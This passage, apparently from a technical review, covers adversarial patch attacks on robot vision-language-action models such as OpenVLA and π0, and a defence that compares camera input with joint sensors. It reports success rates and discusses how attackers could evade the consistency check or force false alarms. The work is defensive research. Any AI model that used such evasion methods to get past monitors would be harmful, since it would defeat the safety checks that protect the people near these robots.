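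They tested OpenVLA against seven patch attacks and a "phantom robot", a picture of an extra arm added to the scene. They tested π0 against the phantom and three of the patch attacks: VLA-Hijack, which suppresses the real robot's features, UPA-RFAS, and EDPA, the attack by Xu and colleagues. The attackers designed the patches on one group of LIBERO tasks and used them on all four. Averaged over the four groups, with 100 runs in each, the success rates were:

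| Model and attack | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, no attack | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| OpenVLA, each of the eight attacks | 0–4.8% | 60.3–64.5% |
| π0, no attack | 92.0% | 91.8% |
| π0, VLA-Hijack | 21.3% | 89.3% |
| π0, phantom robot | 45.3% | 83.0% |
| π0, UPA-RFAS | 76.3% | 91.5% |
| π0, EDPA | 81.5% | 92.3% |

A real robot arm running OpenVLA put a toy duck into a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without an attack, 5 of 20 with a patch, and 16 of 20 with the patch and the defence.

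The joint sensors helped most against the phantom robot, which looks natural. For OpenVLA, the best image-only detector scored an attacked image higher than a clean one 78% of the time, compared with 97% for the new defence. Against ordinary patches, the best image-only detectors did almost as well as the new defence.

### Sensors that fail together

Every method in this section assumes that the attacker can reach only some of the sensors, and this assumption can fail when sensors share a weakness. One patch may mislead two cameras that feed the same network if it is in view of both. The drone's two flight controllers each had a satellite receiver, and a false radio signal strong enough to mislead one would probably mislead the other. If both receivers gave the same false position, the software would detect no conflict and might leave the true position off its list.

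Secure connections don't solve this. Al-Eryani points out that authenticating a channel doesn't make its content true, and gives the example of a phone that accurately reports a bad connection its owner has deliberately caused. Similarly, a digital signature can show that an image came from the right camera, but it can't rule out that someone put a patch in front of the camera.

If the attacker can control every measurement, no honest sensors remain to limit the error. In Al-Eryani's model, three trusted channels, which the attacker couldn't influence, were enough to determine the state even if all six others were attacked at once. Where to put trusted sensors isn't obvious. With only two trusted channels, the network tolerated two attacked channels when the trusted ones were next to each other, but only one when they were far apart.

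If a system passes the 2s test by a very small margin, a little noise causes a large error in the estimate, as with badly placed landmarks. In Al-Eryani's model, an error of less than 1% in the dynamics could change the calculated number of tolerable attacks by a factor of three. He therefore recommends stating the margin along with the number.

### Attacks on the consistency check

An attacker who knows about a consistency check can design an attack to pass it. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding their own mismatch score to the attacker's objective. Patches that still did a lot of harm were easy to detect, and those that avoided detection did little more harm than random noise. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only variants of a single attack on one model and one group of tasks, and a better search might find a patch that does a lot of harm and avoids detection.

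An attacker can also evade the defence without such a search. A patch that makes the network misjudge a cup's position without changing the robot's appearance creates no mismatch with the joint sensors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that such attacks need detailed knowledge of the task and are less likely to work on other tasks. An attacker who could falsify the joint readings to match the false image would also pass the check.

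An attacker's goal may be to cause an alarm. Al-Eryani's monitor switches to the simpler controller whenever any plausible state is too close to the limit. This keeps the network safe as long as the true state is among the plausible ones, but an attacker who can push the network far enough can force the switch at will. Similarly, if a drone hovers whenever its filter finds no safe input, an attacker who can create that situation can stop it from finishing its flight.
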